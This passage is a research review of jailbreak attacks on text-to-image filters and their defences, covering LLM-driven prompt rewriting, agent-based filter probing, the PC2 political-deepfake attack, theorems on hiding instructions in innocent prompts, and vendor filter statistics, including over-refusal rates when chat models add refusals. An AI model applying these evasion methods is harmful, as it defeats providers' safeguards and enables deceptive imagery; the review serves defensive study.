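A language model's knowledge also doesn't help when the generator no longer responds to any description of a concept. Against the erasure method MACE, pictures from untuned PromptTune's rewrites matched the harmful requests slightly less well than pictures from the original prompts. Jiang and colleagues concede that models with erased concepts remain hard to attack without access to the target. On a separate set of violent prompts, the untuned rewrites passed the keyword list less often than the originals (53% against 62%), presumably because the language model had no information about which words were on the list.

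Most of these figures count prompts that passed a filter, whether or not the picture was prohibited, so they set an upper limit on real success.

A language model can also read the target's responses and revise its attempts. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) divides this work among several language-model agents. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), which calls the system Atlas, one agent works out what triggers the filter and revises the prompt, and another scores the candidates and submits the best. The attack averaged 3 to 4 queries against a keyword list and 11 to 15 against text classifiers, and 82% to 90% of its prompts got past the classifiers. The provider would see a short series of fluent prompts with no fixed pattern of substitutions.

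More recent work still uses the target's feedback. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for treating filters as fixed barriers. Its method distinguishes between refusals, blocks and softened pictures, and uses them to work out how the target's defences operate.

The provider can use the same language models as the attacker to generate rewrites in bulk, find those that pass its filter, and train on them without waiting for an attack. Jiang and colleagues suggest using their attack model this way when training a generator.

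### Approaches that other people have found

An attacker can also reuse what someone else has discovered. Hsu and colleagues point out that Ring-A-Bell comes with a database of sensitive concepts that any user can turn into prompts. A finished prompt may no longer work, however, if the provider has since updated a filter or started rewriting prompts.

Success also depends partly on chance, as it did for SneakyPrompt. In the tests in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, prompts that had worked once passed the text filters every time they were reused, but passed the filters that check the image only 50% to 68% of the time.

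Starting from a prompt written by another method can shorten a search, even if that prompt doesn't quite work. Jiang and colleagues ran SneakyPrompt from its usual starting point and again from a prompt written by tuned PromptTune. Against the text classifier, the average number of queries fell from 5.6–10.5 to 2.3–3.6, depending on the set of prompts, and the pass rate rose from 46–88% to 96–98%. Across all five safeguards and three sets of prompts, starting from the PromptTune prompt reduced the number of queries in 14 of 15 cases.

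Providers can observe more when attackers share prompts than when they prepare their own, because providers can match the copies in a shared history and can also read the published prompts. People who share a method are harder to spot because each of them generates new prompts. Researchers' precautions only partly reflect this difference. Jiang and colleagues plan to restrict access to their training data and tuned model, whereas Choi, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *PC2*, publish their attack code but release the prompts only to verified researchers.

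### Political images: one round of attack and defence

In a paper for the ACM security conference CCS in November 2026, Choi and colleagues describe an attack on OpenAI's image service and a defence. They wrote 240 requests for realistic pictures of 36 public figures in invented, inflammatory scenes, such as a serving politician holding an extremist flag. In November 2025 they sent these through ChatGPT's web interface to the generator gpt-image-1, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 as the language model handling the conversation. The service blocked all 240 direct requests with each of the three language models.

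They then had a language model express each request indirectly, in many versions, and chose among the versions by estimating how politically sensitive a filter would find them. An attempt succeeded only if

- the service returned a picture,
- the picture kept the political meaning, and
- the public figure was recognisable.

Five people judged the pictures. They agreed closely in a trial round, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and then divided the main set among themselves.

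| Share of the 240 requests that succeeded | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indirect, version chosen at random | 27.9% | 25.4% | 31.7% |
| Indirect, version chosen by score | 86.3% | 68.3% | 76.3% |
| Chosen by score, against the text layer of the defence | 18.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| Chosen by score, against both layers | 11.7% | missing | missing |

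Attacks designed for other subjects mostly failed because the person had to be recognisable. On the 121 requests that involved an object or a gesture, PC2 succeeded 87.6% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 0% for DACA, 5.0% for PGJ and 8.3% for SurrogatePrompt, a similar attack. DACA's pictures showed anonymous people, and PGJ replaced the political symbols with harmless objects. These attacks would have scored much higher if Choi and colleagues had counted every returned picture as a success.

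PC2 also needed information from the target. The best way of choosing a version differed between the three language models, so Choi and colleagues first tried 60 requests at each of four settings on each model. These 240 trial requests per model count toward the queries needed to find a successful attack, and add about one query for each goal in the main test. Some goals also took more than one query because the service returned a question about which of several interpretations the user wanted, and the researchers had to answer it. Choi and colleagues do not report the average number of queries per goal.

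Google's Nano Banana Pro had much weaker barriers. It returned pictures for 76.7% of the direct requests, and the indirect versions raised this only to 85.4%. Midjourney did not support 17 of the 36 people, and rewording the requests can't do much to change that.

The defence has a layer for text and a layer for pictures. The text layer rewords each prompt more uniformly to make it easier for the service's filter to judge. On GPT-4o, 44 of the 240 attack prompts still got through. The picture layer is LlavaGuard, an open-weight vision-language model, with an added description of what makes a picture of a politician misleading. LlavaGuard flagged 33 of 207 pictures from the attack without that description and 99 with it. With the description, it also flagged 1 of 207 harmless pictures of politicians. Three conventional picture filters, built mainly to detect explicit content, caught at most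 15% of the attack pictures when allowed to flag 1% of the harmless ones.

Of the 44 pictures that got past the text layer, LlavaGuard caught 16. The other 28 got through, giving the attack a final success rate of 11.7%. Either layer alone would have been less effective, and an operator could install both without training a new model.

The study doesn't report how the text layer affects legitimate requests, which could matter a great deal for political satire or news illustration. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers also tried giving the language model a strict instruction. The instruction stopped every attack, but in some cases it also led the model to reject every harmless political request tested.

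Choi and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. They replayed prompts they had prepared for the undefended service, so 11.7% is the success rate for an attacker unaware of the defence. Both layers consist of parts that anyone can obtain, so an attacker who knew about the defence could run a close copy as a surrogate and keep only the prompts that passed. He would also know from the paper where to look for weaknesses, since LlavaGuard often failed to recognise who was in the picture.

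Even without such preparation, repeated attempts would help. If each attempt had an independent 11.7% chance of success, ten attempts at each goal would achieve 71% of the goals, though real attempts are not fully independent.

### Fewer queries to the target, more work elsewhere

The table below gives the number of queries each attack sends to its target, excluding queries to the attacker's own models. The Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion results come from Lyu and colleagues' test on DALL·E 3, and the SneakyPrompt results come from Jiang and colleagues. All success rates are per prompt. "Passed" means only that the prompt got through the filter.

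| Attack | Year | Access | Target | Queries per goal | Reported success | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 2023 | surrogate text encoder | DALL·E 3 | 0 to prepare, at least 1 to deliver | 27.0% nudity, 51.3% violence | six people |
| SneakyPrompt | 2023 | target's responses | SDXL-Turbo with text classifier | 5.6–10.5 | 46–88% passed | the filter |
| MMA-Diffusion | 2024 | surrogate text encoder | DALL·E 3 | 0 to prepare, at least 1 to deliver | 28.7% nudity, 25.8% violence | six people |
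| Atlas (agents) | 2024 | target's responses, language models | generators with various filters | about 3–15 | 82–100% passed | the filters |
| PLA | 2025 | target's pictures, unfiltered surrogate | DALL·E 3 | missing | 45.1% nudity, 52.0% violence | six people |
| PromptTune, untuned | 2026 | language model only | SDXL-Turbo with text classifier | 1 | 23–29% passed | the filter |
| PromptTune, tuned | 2026 | target's responses during training | SDXL-Turbo with text classifier | 1, after at least 132,000 in training | 70–83% passed | the filter |
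| FGD-Jail | 2026 | surrogate filters and text encoder | six combinations of filter and generator | 0 to prepare, at least 1 to deliver | 29.2% or 33.3% on average | two automated classifiers |
| PC2 | 2026 | target's responses, language model | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | missing | 86.3%, 68.3%, 76.3% | five people |

The number of queries needed didn't fall steadily from year to year, and in 2023 Ring-A-Bell could already prepare a prompt without any. Attackers have gained more ways to search for prompts without querying the target, but these usually have a drawback. Against the same text classifier, a single unaided rewrite passed about a quarter of the time, while SneakyPrompt passed between 46% and 88% of the time with 6 to 10 queries.

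Attackers leave the least evidence for query-history detection when they prepare their prompts on a stand-in for the target. *Mind the Gap* argues that exposure to monitoring is a drawback of attacks that query the target, but it does not measure how often providers notice them. Preparing on a stand-in works only while the stand-in resembles the target. If the resemblance is poor and a prepared prompt has, say, a 25% chance of working, the attacker will fail three times on average before each success, and the provider can see those failures. Providers can reduce the resemblance by using filters that differ from the public ones and changing them from time to time.

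Keeping a filter private protects much less against an attacker who learns from the target's responses, because he doesn't need a stand-in that resembles the target. The provider has to detect his search instead, and a good starting prompt makes that difficult. On the shortest of Jiang and colleagues' three sets of prompts, starting from PromptTune's output cut SneakyPrompt's average from 10.5 queries to 2.3 against the text classifier. At that average, the attacker makes about one failed request before he succeeds, and an honest customer who rewords a wrongly refused prompt produces the same pattern.

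## 2021–2025: proofs about the limits of filtering and what they leave open

Nearly every filter tested so far has let some prohibited pictures through, and a better filter might have caught them. Several theorists have asked whether any filter could be good enough. Their proofs concern text models and simple classifiers, so how far they apply to image generators depends on each proof's conditions.

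### A puzzle that takes time to solve

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Operators want fast filters because they cost little, and an operator who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use it in place of the model.

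Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Lin, 2026) describes this as a way to hide a message so that recovering it takes far more sequential computation than hiding it, even with many computers working in parallel. Its ordinary uses include sealed-bid auctions and electronic voting.

To make the best-known kind of puzzle, a person multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, then chooses a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

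s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The solver has to square r, take the remainder, square that, and so on t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. With n = 33, r = 5 and t = 10, the ten squarings give

5 → 25 → 31 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31

The maker can take a shortcut because he knows that 33 = 3 × 11. He calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 20, and keeps the remainder, 4. He then calculates 5⁴ = 625 and divides it by 33, which also leaves the solution, 31.

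Anyone can factor 33, and the sequence soon repeats, so a real puzzle uses an n with hundreds of digits. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings in a row, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but decades of cryptographic practice support the assumption. A large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle.

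### Hiding the puzzle in an innocent prompt

The theorem on prompt filters begins with a language model, M, and an innocent prompt generator, G, which is a program that writes harmless prompts with plenty of variety. Ball and colleagues then construct an adversarial prompt generator, G′, and an altered model, M′, which work together as follows:

1. G′ encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits.
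2. G′ writes a prompt just as G would, but uses these bits for the random choices between words.
3. M′ works out from the finished prompt which bits produced it.
4. M′ solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. If it finds no instruction, it responds to the prompt as M would.

Suppose G is describing a boat and has four equally likely colours to choose from. Two random bits pick the colour, with 00 for red, 01 for blue, 10 for green and 11 for white. If the next two bits of the encrypted message are used instead, and they are 10, the boat is green, and a program with a copy of G can recover the 10 from the word "green". The prompt looks normal because the encrypted bits are practically indistinguishable from random ones.

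A filter with enough time to solve the puzzle could also find the instruction, so the theorem applies only to filters much faster than M′. If M′ takes roughly t steps, the filter must take fewer than about t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Such a filter must block prompts from G and G′ at almost the same rate, and the difference shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get larger. If it blocks 1% of the innocent prompts, it will also block about 1% of the disguised ones. It could therefore block most of the disguised prompts only by blocking most of the innocent ones.

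### Some model defeats every fast filter

The theorem shows that there is a model that defeats every fast filter. It doesn't show that any particular product has this weakness, or that an attacker could exploit it in a few queries. No company would knowingly sell M′, because it contains a program for finding hidden instructions and, in the formal version, a list of harmful instructions to compare with what it decrypts.

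Ball and colleagues concede that the model is contrived, but they argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as computer programs. That attack used a weakness once considered theoretical and cost its victims more than $60 million. The comparison is a reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning. But the Ethereum thief exploited a flaw in contracts already in use, while none of the attacks on image generators described so far relies on a model that solves hidden puzzles.

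Two variants of the theorem cover filters that are allowed to take much longer. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model publishes a key for encrypting messages to it, no filter that runs in a feasible time can recognise the disguised prompts. Both variants require the model to cooperate with the attacker. Another variant covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, as some image services do. It shows that a hidden instruction can survive any rewriting that a suitable watermark would survive, but nobody has devised a watermark that provably survives every rewording that keeps the meaning.

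The proof about prompts doesn't depend on the model's output being text, so a developer could in principle build an image generator that decodes a hidden instruction before drawing. There is little reason to expect ordinary generators to do this, because their text encoders, such as CLIP, put every prompt through the same short computation and are trained to represent descriptions of pictures. Services in which a language model reasons about the request before the image is drawn come closer to meeting the proof's conditions, because the language model can carry out longer instructions.

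A more ordinary version of this imbalance already affects image services. A small, fast filter may fail to detect what an indirect description refers to, even when a larger generator can draw it. This is a practical weakness, though, and a larger filter can reduce it. The theorem also applies only to filters that work outside the model. Latent Guard, GuardT2I and SafeGuider read the generator's embedding of the prompt, so they have access to part of its computation, but they could still miss anything the generator computes later.

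### Output filters and harm that is hard to recognise

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters under different assumptions. For any language model M whose outputs vary enough, they construct a model M′ whose outputs no practical filter can distinguish from M's, even if the filter uses more computing time than the model. They also construct the measure of harm, which counts an output of M′ as harmful if solving a time-lock puzzle hidden in it reveals a harmful message. The measure represents what happens in the world after the output's release, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

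The theorem therefore covers harm that is very hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a long business plan that would save money by subtly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes this condition when discussing the theorem.

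A prohibited picture usually has to be recognisable to do harm. If a viewer can see at a glance that a picture is gory, revealing the harm doesn't take a long computation, and an output filter can inspect the same pixels as the viewer. The theorem would apply to a picture that only carried a hidden message, but image filters aren't meant to stop hidden messages.

A program that is practical to run may still struggle with judgments that are easy for a person. For example, the vision-language model that judged the T2I-RiskyPrompt pictures missed nearly all those of illegal trade when it had only general definitions. But this result applies to one model and one set of definitions, and the theorem gives no reason to think that better programs can't overcome the problem.

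In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues give another argument against output filters. If a model can scramble its output in any reversible way the user specifies, a filter can't determine whether a harmless-looking text is a scrambled version of a harmful one, so it has to allow everything or nothing. They admit that language models often make mistakes with such instructions unless the models can use outside tools. Text-to-image generators seem even less able to apply an exact transformation to their own pixels.

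### What a picture doesn't show

Some rules depend on facts outside the picture, and a filter that has only the picture cannot determine those facts, however much computing time it uses. Google's policy, for example, prohibits intimate imagery without consent. A filter may detect intimate imagery, but the same pixels could show someone who agreed to the picture or someone who knows nothing about it.

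| Possible violation | What an output filter can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | the injury | usually nothing relevant |
| Intimate imagery without consent | nudity or a sexual pose | whether the person agreed |
| Harassment of a private individual | a face and a humiliating scene | who the person is, or whether the person exists |
| Fake news picture | a realistic flood or riot | whether someone will present it as real |
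| Forged receipt | a realistic receipt | whether someone will claim money with it |

Suppose 1,000 customers request the same picture of a receipt, and 20 of them intend to commit fraud with it. A filter that always gives the same picture the same verdict must either miss all 20 violations or wrongly refuse the other 980 customers. A larger filter would have the same problem, because the picture doesn't show which customers intend fraud. The prompt might mention the purpose, but a fraudster can leave it out.

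A filter can check whether an image shows a well-known person by comparing faces, although LlavaGuard often failed to recognise politicians in Choi and colleagues' tests. It can't do the same for private people unless the operator collects photographs of them, which would create a privacy problem. When a customer uploads a photograph to edit, the operator knows that the request may involve a real person and could ask the customer to confirm that the person consents, but it would have to rely on the customer's word.

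### Permitted pieces, prohibited whole

Even a filter that correctly judges every output may fail if the violation arises only when a user combines several outputs. Glukhov and colleagues represent a prohibited text, w, as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and does the joining. Their examples are malicious programs made up of functions that each have legitimate uses. A filter that sees one conversation at a time has no way of knowing what the user will do with the piece.

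In the most extreme version, the model is allowed only two different replies, but the user can still extract a prohibited text by having the model reveal one bit with each choice of reply. This assumes that the model follows the coding instructions perfectly and that no prompt filter blocks them. Extracting a 100-kilobyte image file this way would take 800,000 queries, one for each bit.

In the ordinary version of the attack, the user must already know S and which pieces to request. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that supplies single letters doesn't usefully help someone who must already know the whole text to arrange them. The attack is therefore most useful when the pieces are hard to produce but easy to join.

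Pictures can meet this condition. A service might permit a picture of a politician waving and a picture of an empty street, and a user could combine them in ordinary editing software to suggest a visit that never happened. The service's output filter never checks the combined picture. Splitting works when harmless elements violate the rules only in combination, but it does little for a gory injury, because the piece that shows the injury is already prohibited. The generator may also contribute little if the user could have found both pieces in a photo library.

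The output filter can inspect the combined result only if the user asks the service to combine the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat filtering as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Stateful detection is one kind of monitoring, but it would have to recognise that several dissimilar and individually harmless requests belong together.

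### How many queries an attacker must make

An operator could accept that attacks exist if each one required enough queries to be expensive or conspicuous. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved lower bounds on the number of queries needed to attack image-style classifiers. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the training method, but not the training examples or the random choices made in training. He therefore has to learn about the finished classifier by submitting inputs and reading the labels it returns.

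After his queries, the attacker must produce a rule for making small changes to inputs. He succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule for someone who knew the classifier completely. Let s be the largest share of possible classifiers on which any one rule succeeds, and κ the attacker's permitted chance of failure. The number of queries, q, must then satisfy

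q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

An attacker who gets q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases, so he can choose among at most 2^q rules. If each rule works on only one possible classifier in a million and κ is 1%, he needs at least 20 queries. A real attack may need many more.

The minimum number of queries an attack needs is high when the classifier's decision boundary is unpredictable, especially when the attacker can infer little about the rest of the boundary from one part. Głuch and Urbanke illustrate this with classifiers that have to tell apart points on two parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary depends on the local examples. The number of queries needed to attack it grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A classifier that separates the lines with a single straight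 boundary is far easier to attack, because the attacker can locate two points on that boundary by repeated halving, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the training set.

Another of their results links the minimum to accuracy:

q ≥ log₂(η / (3Cδ))

Here η is the share of inputs on which a fully informed attacker could cause an error, δ is the classifier's ordinary error rate, and C limits how much more likely an error is on any single input than on average. With η at 50%, C at 1 and an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs at least 5 queries. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the minimum only to 18. An operator can also add randomness to a classifier to make its boundary less predictable, but Głuch and Urbanke's guarantee for this defence weakens as the number of values per input grows.

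None of these results guarantees that an attack on an image generator will take many queries. The attacker needs only one prompt that works, not a rule that works across a range of inputs, and may already know a lot about the filter. In Głuch and Urbanke's setting, an attacker who knows the training examples and can repeat the training exactly needs no queries. A real attacker can approximate this knowledge with a surrogate model, or avoid the search entirely by using a prompt someone else has published.

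Image services also return more than a single label. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which derives a similar bound for language models, finds that the minimum number of queries is inversely proportional to how much each reply reveals about what the attacker needs to know. The bound therefore supports withholding details such as confidence scores and which filtering stage blocked a request. It doesn't give a useful minimum for an attacker who already has a good first guess.

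### A practical reply from text models

Imperfect filters can still make attacks harder. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published detailed evidence of this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a system with one classifier for the user's text and another for the model's response. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples from it, including translations, paraphrases and known attack methods. The output classifier reassesses the response after every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop it partway through.

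The tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly all prohibited questions in a subject. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for an approach that got the prototype to answer ten prohibited questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, none of the 113 submitted reports described an approach that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

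That prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for any company to offer it as a product. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test using attacks withheld from its training, it reduced their success rate from 86% to less than 5%. But the 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this later version.

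Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and have the model put them back together. This resembles the method in Glukhov and colleagues' argument but takes place within one conversation. Attackers could also ask for responses in disguised language that seemed harmless when read without the question. These methods made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another.

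Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the question. This required more computation, so they added a first stage that requires less. In the final system, a small program called a probe reads numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its response. The probe sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. An operator can read these numbers from inside the model, but the outside filters in Ball and colleagues' theorem cannot.

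The table compares the systems, with computing use shown relative to the earlier design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
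| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the earlier design. The evidence that it is harder to attack is weaker. If it were no harder to attack than the earlier design, 198,000 queries would have uncovered 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of uncovering one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

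Even so, the final system withstood about 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The system refused one ordinary request in 2,000. The impossibility proofs don't rule out this kind of success, because they don't establish how much effort an attack on a particular system must take.

Image services may not be able to reproduce it. An attacker seeking instructions for a weapon needs reliable answers to many connected questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Someone who wants a single prohibited picture needs to succeed only once, and at the same rate would have a 60% chance on the first attempt.

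An equally strict image filter would probably refuse far more legitimate requests, because violence, nudity and politicians are common subjects in art, journalism and satire. Few ordinary customers ask how to make chemical weapons, though Sharma and colleagues still found that false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions. A text classifier can also stop a response before the harmful part appears, whereas a diffusion model works on the whole picture at once and its early stages are mostly noise.

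Image generators are easier to defend than text models in one respect. Someone attacking a text model can accept a disguised answer and decode it later, but most people who want a prohibited picture want one that viewers will recognise. The output filter can therefore examine the harmful content undisguised, if the harm is visible at all.

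## 2025–2026: layered commercial systems and their makers' own test figures

Since March 2025, OpenAI has used a reasoning model to check finished images before users see them. The company publishes test results for its filters in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their risks and safeguards. The cards show how the filters have changed since 2023 and how often they fail in OpenAI's own tests.

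### From word lists to a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes classifiers that check the conversation between ChatGPT and the user, blocklists based partly on experience with DALL·E 2, and a step in which ChatGPT rewrites the prompt. Early testing had shown that innocent words can describe images that look just like prohibited content. OpenAI took this weakness of prompt filters as a reason to use several layers, including a purpose-built classifier that checked finished images for sexually suggestive content.

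OpenAI also tried to stop DALL·E 3 from drawing any public figures. According to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, the combined safeguards reduced the number of such pictures to zero in a test with 500 synthetic prompts. With no failures in 500 attempts, the true failure rate for similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.6%. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, and OpenAI's own testers found ways around the safeguards.

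GPT-4o's image generation, released in March 2025, added a reasoning monitor. OpenAI trained this multimodal model, which handles both images and text, specifically to reason about content policies. Diffus' *OpenAI's GPT Image 1 4o Image Gen 1*, a repost of OpenAI's launch text, describes a reasoning model that works directly from human-written safety specifications.

A conventional classifier learns a category from labelled examples, while the monitor can apply a rule that depends on context. For example, OpenAI's policy for GPT-4o allows hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral picture but not in one that clearly endorses an extremist agenda. A detector that only recognises the symbol would have to block both kinds of picture or allow both.

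By April 2026, when OpenAI released Images 2.0, the monitor also checked the prompt and any uploaded picture. The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 describes a further check that analyzes the upload and the instruction together. This matters for edits, because a photograph of a receipt and an instruction to change a number may each look harmless unless they are checked together.

| System | Checks before drawing | Checks on the finished picture |
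|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (2023) | text classifiers, blocklists, ChatGPT refusals and rewriting | classifier for sexually suggestive content |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | chat-model refusals, text and image classifiers | classifiers and reasoning monitor |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | safety classifiers, then reasoning monitor | reasoning monitor |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | language-model policy checks, then reasoning monitor | reasoning monitor |

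Ball and colleagues' theorem assumes that prompt filters are fast. A reasoning monitor is slower and can therefore recognise more harmful content, although OpenAI doesn't state in its system cards how much computation or delay the monitor adds.

The monitor also has more to check now that generators are better at drawing text and diagrams. When OpenAI tested whether Images 2.0 could draw instructions for making dangerous biological substances, an expert judged that a few of the results might help a novice. OpenAI therefore wrote a separate biological-risk policy for the monitor and tested it on 772 pictures. It reports that the monitor performed about as well as its filters for text, but gives no percentages. OpenAI kept the additional checks for Images 2.5, although that model stayed below the company's threshold for high biological risk.

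### What GPT-4o's extra refusals cost

The GPT-4o card reports both unsafe output and over-refusal. OpenAI ran the tests twice, first with only the prompt and image filters, then with the chat model also able to refuse. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted to failure rates.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output: filters only | With chat-model refusals | Over-refusal: filters only | With chat-model refusals |
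|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals cut the remaining unsafe output by about a third but more than doubled over-refusal. Both effects were largest for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. The refusals made much less difference for erotic content, where unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%.

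The prompts based on real-world use have the lowest rate of over-refusal and, surprisingly, the highest rate of unsafe output. OpenAI describes them as representative of the requests the service receives, but it chose examples from across its safety categories, so 6.8% is probably not the rate for all requests. OpenAI also doesn't specify in the card whether each rate is a share of all the prompts or only of those that could produce that kind of error.

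In the category of instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI lists 25 prompts from outside testers and a safety score of 0.999. If each prompt had received one yes-or-no verdict, the closest possible scores would be 0.96 and 1. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs, but the card doesn't describe the calculation.

Tuning a classifier to avoid one kind of error can make the opposite error common. At launch, OpenAI didn't let users edit photographs of children, so it needed a classifier to distinguish children from adults. It set the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children but only 77.6% of those of adults. The system would therefore have refused some adults who tried to edit photographs of themselves.

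The rules also changed between systems. In the DALL·E 3 test, any recognisable public figure counted as a failure, but GPT-4o may draw adult public figures, within limits, unless they opt out. Because a picture that broke the rules in 2023 could be acceptable in 2025, the two systems' failure rates can't be compared directly.

### How much each layer caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 also shows whether the prompt layer, the image layer or both would have stopped each picture that the automated grader judged a violation. The table rearranges the card's totals.

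| Violating pictures caught by | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Image layer only | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Prompt layer only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Neither layer | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

The image layer was the stronger of the two. In standard mode, the system missed 27 pictures. It would have missed 156 without the image layer and 87 without the prompt layer.

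A second layer is most valuable when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed

0.127 × 0.228 × 685 ≈ 20 pictures

The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, independent mistakes would have left about 56 pictures, and the actual number was 58. The layers therefore shared few weaknesses on these prompts, but an attacker can look for prompts that both layers miss.

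The prompt layer caught 77.2% of the violating pictures in standard mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode. The layer didn't necessarily work less well in thinking mode, which probably turns prohibited requests into safe pictures most reliably when the request is obvious. The violating pictures that remain would then come mainly from prompts harder for any filter to recognise.

### Images 2.5 and 2.6

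OpenAI tested two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and the faster Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same test for comparison. Each prompt led to a safe picture, a block, or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown, sexual prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 0.52% |
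| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 2.07% |

Sunburst blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and drew a safe picture for 10.4%. It blocked only 9.2% of the political prompts, while 90.4% ended in a picture that the grader considered safe. The political result depends heavily on how well the grader recognises misleading pictures, while the sexual result depends more on the filters.

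OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the release. According to Arab 48's account of that card, OpenAI tested 3,077 difficult prompts, and unsafe pictures got past the safeguards on 1.72% of them with the new Sunburst and 2.14% with the new Flare. OpenAI also set some limits more strictly for animations than for still pictures.

Both figures are higher than those in the previous card, but they don't show that the safeguards got worse. OpenAI also ran the 2.5 models on the new test and found no statistically significant overall difference. So either the 2.5 models did worse on the new test than on the old one, or the apparent increase is within the range of chance.

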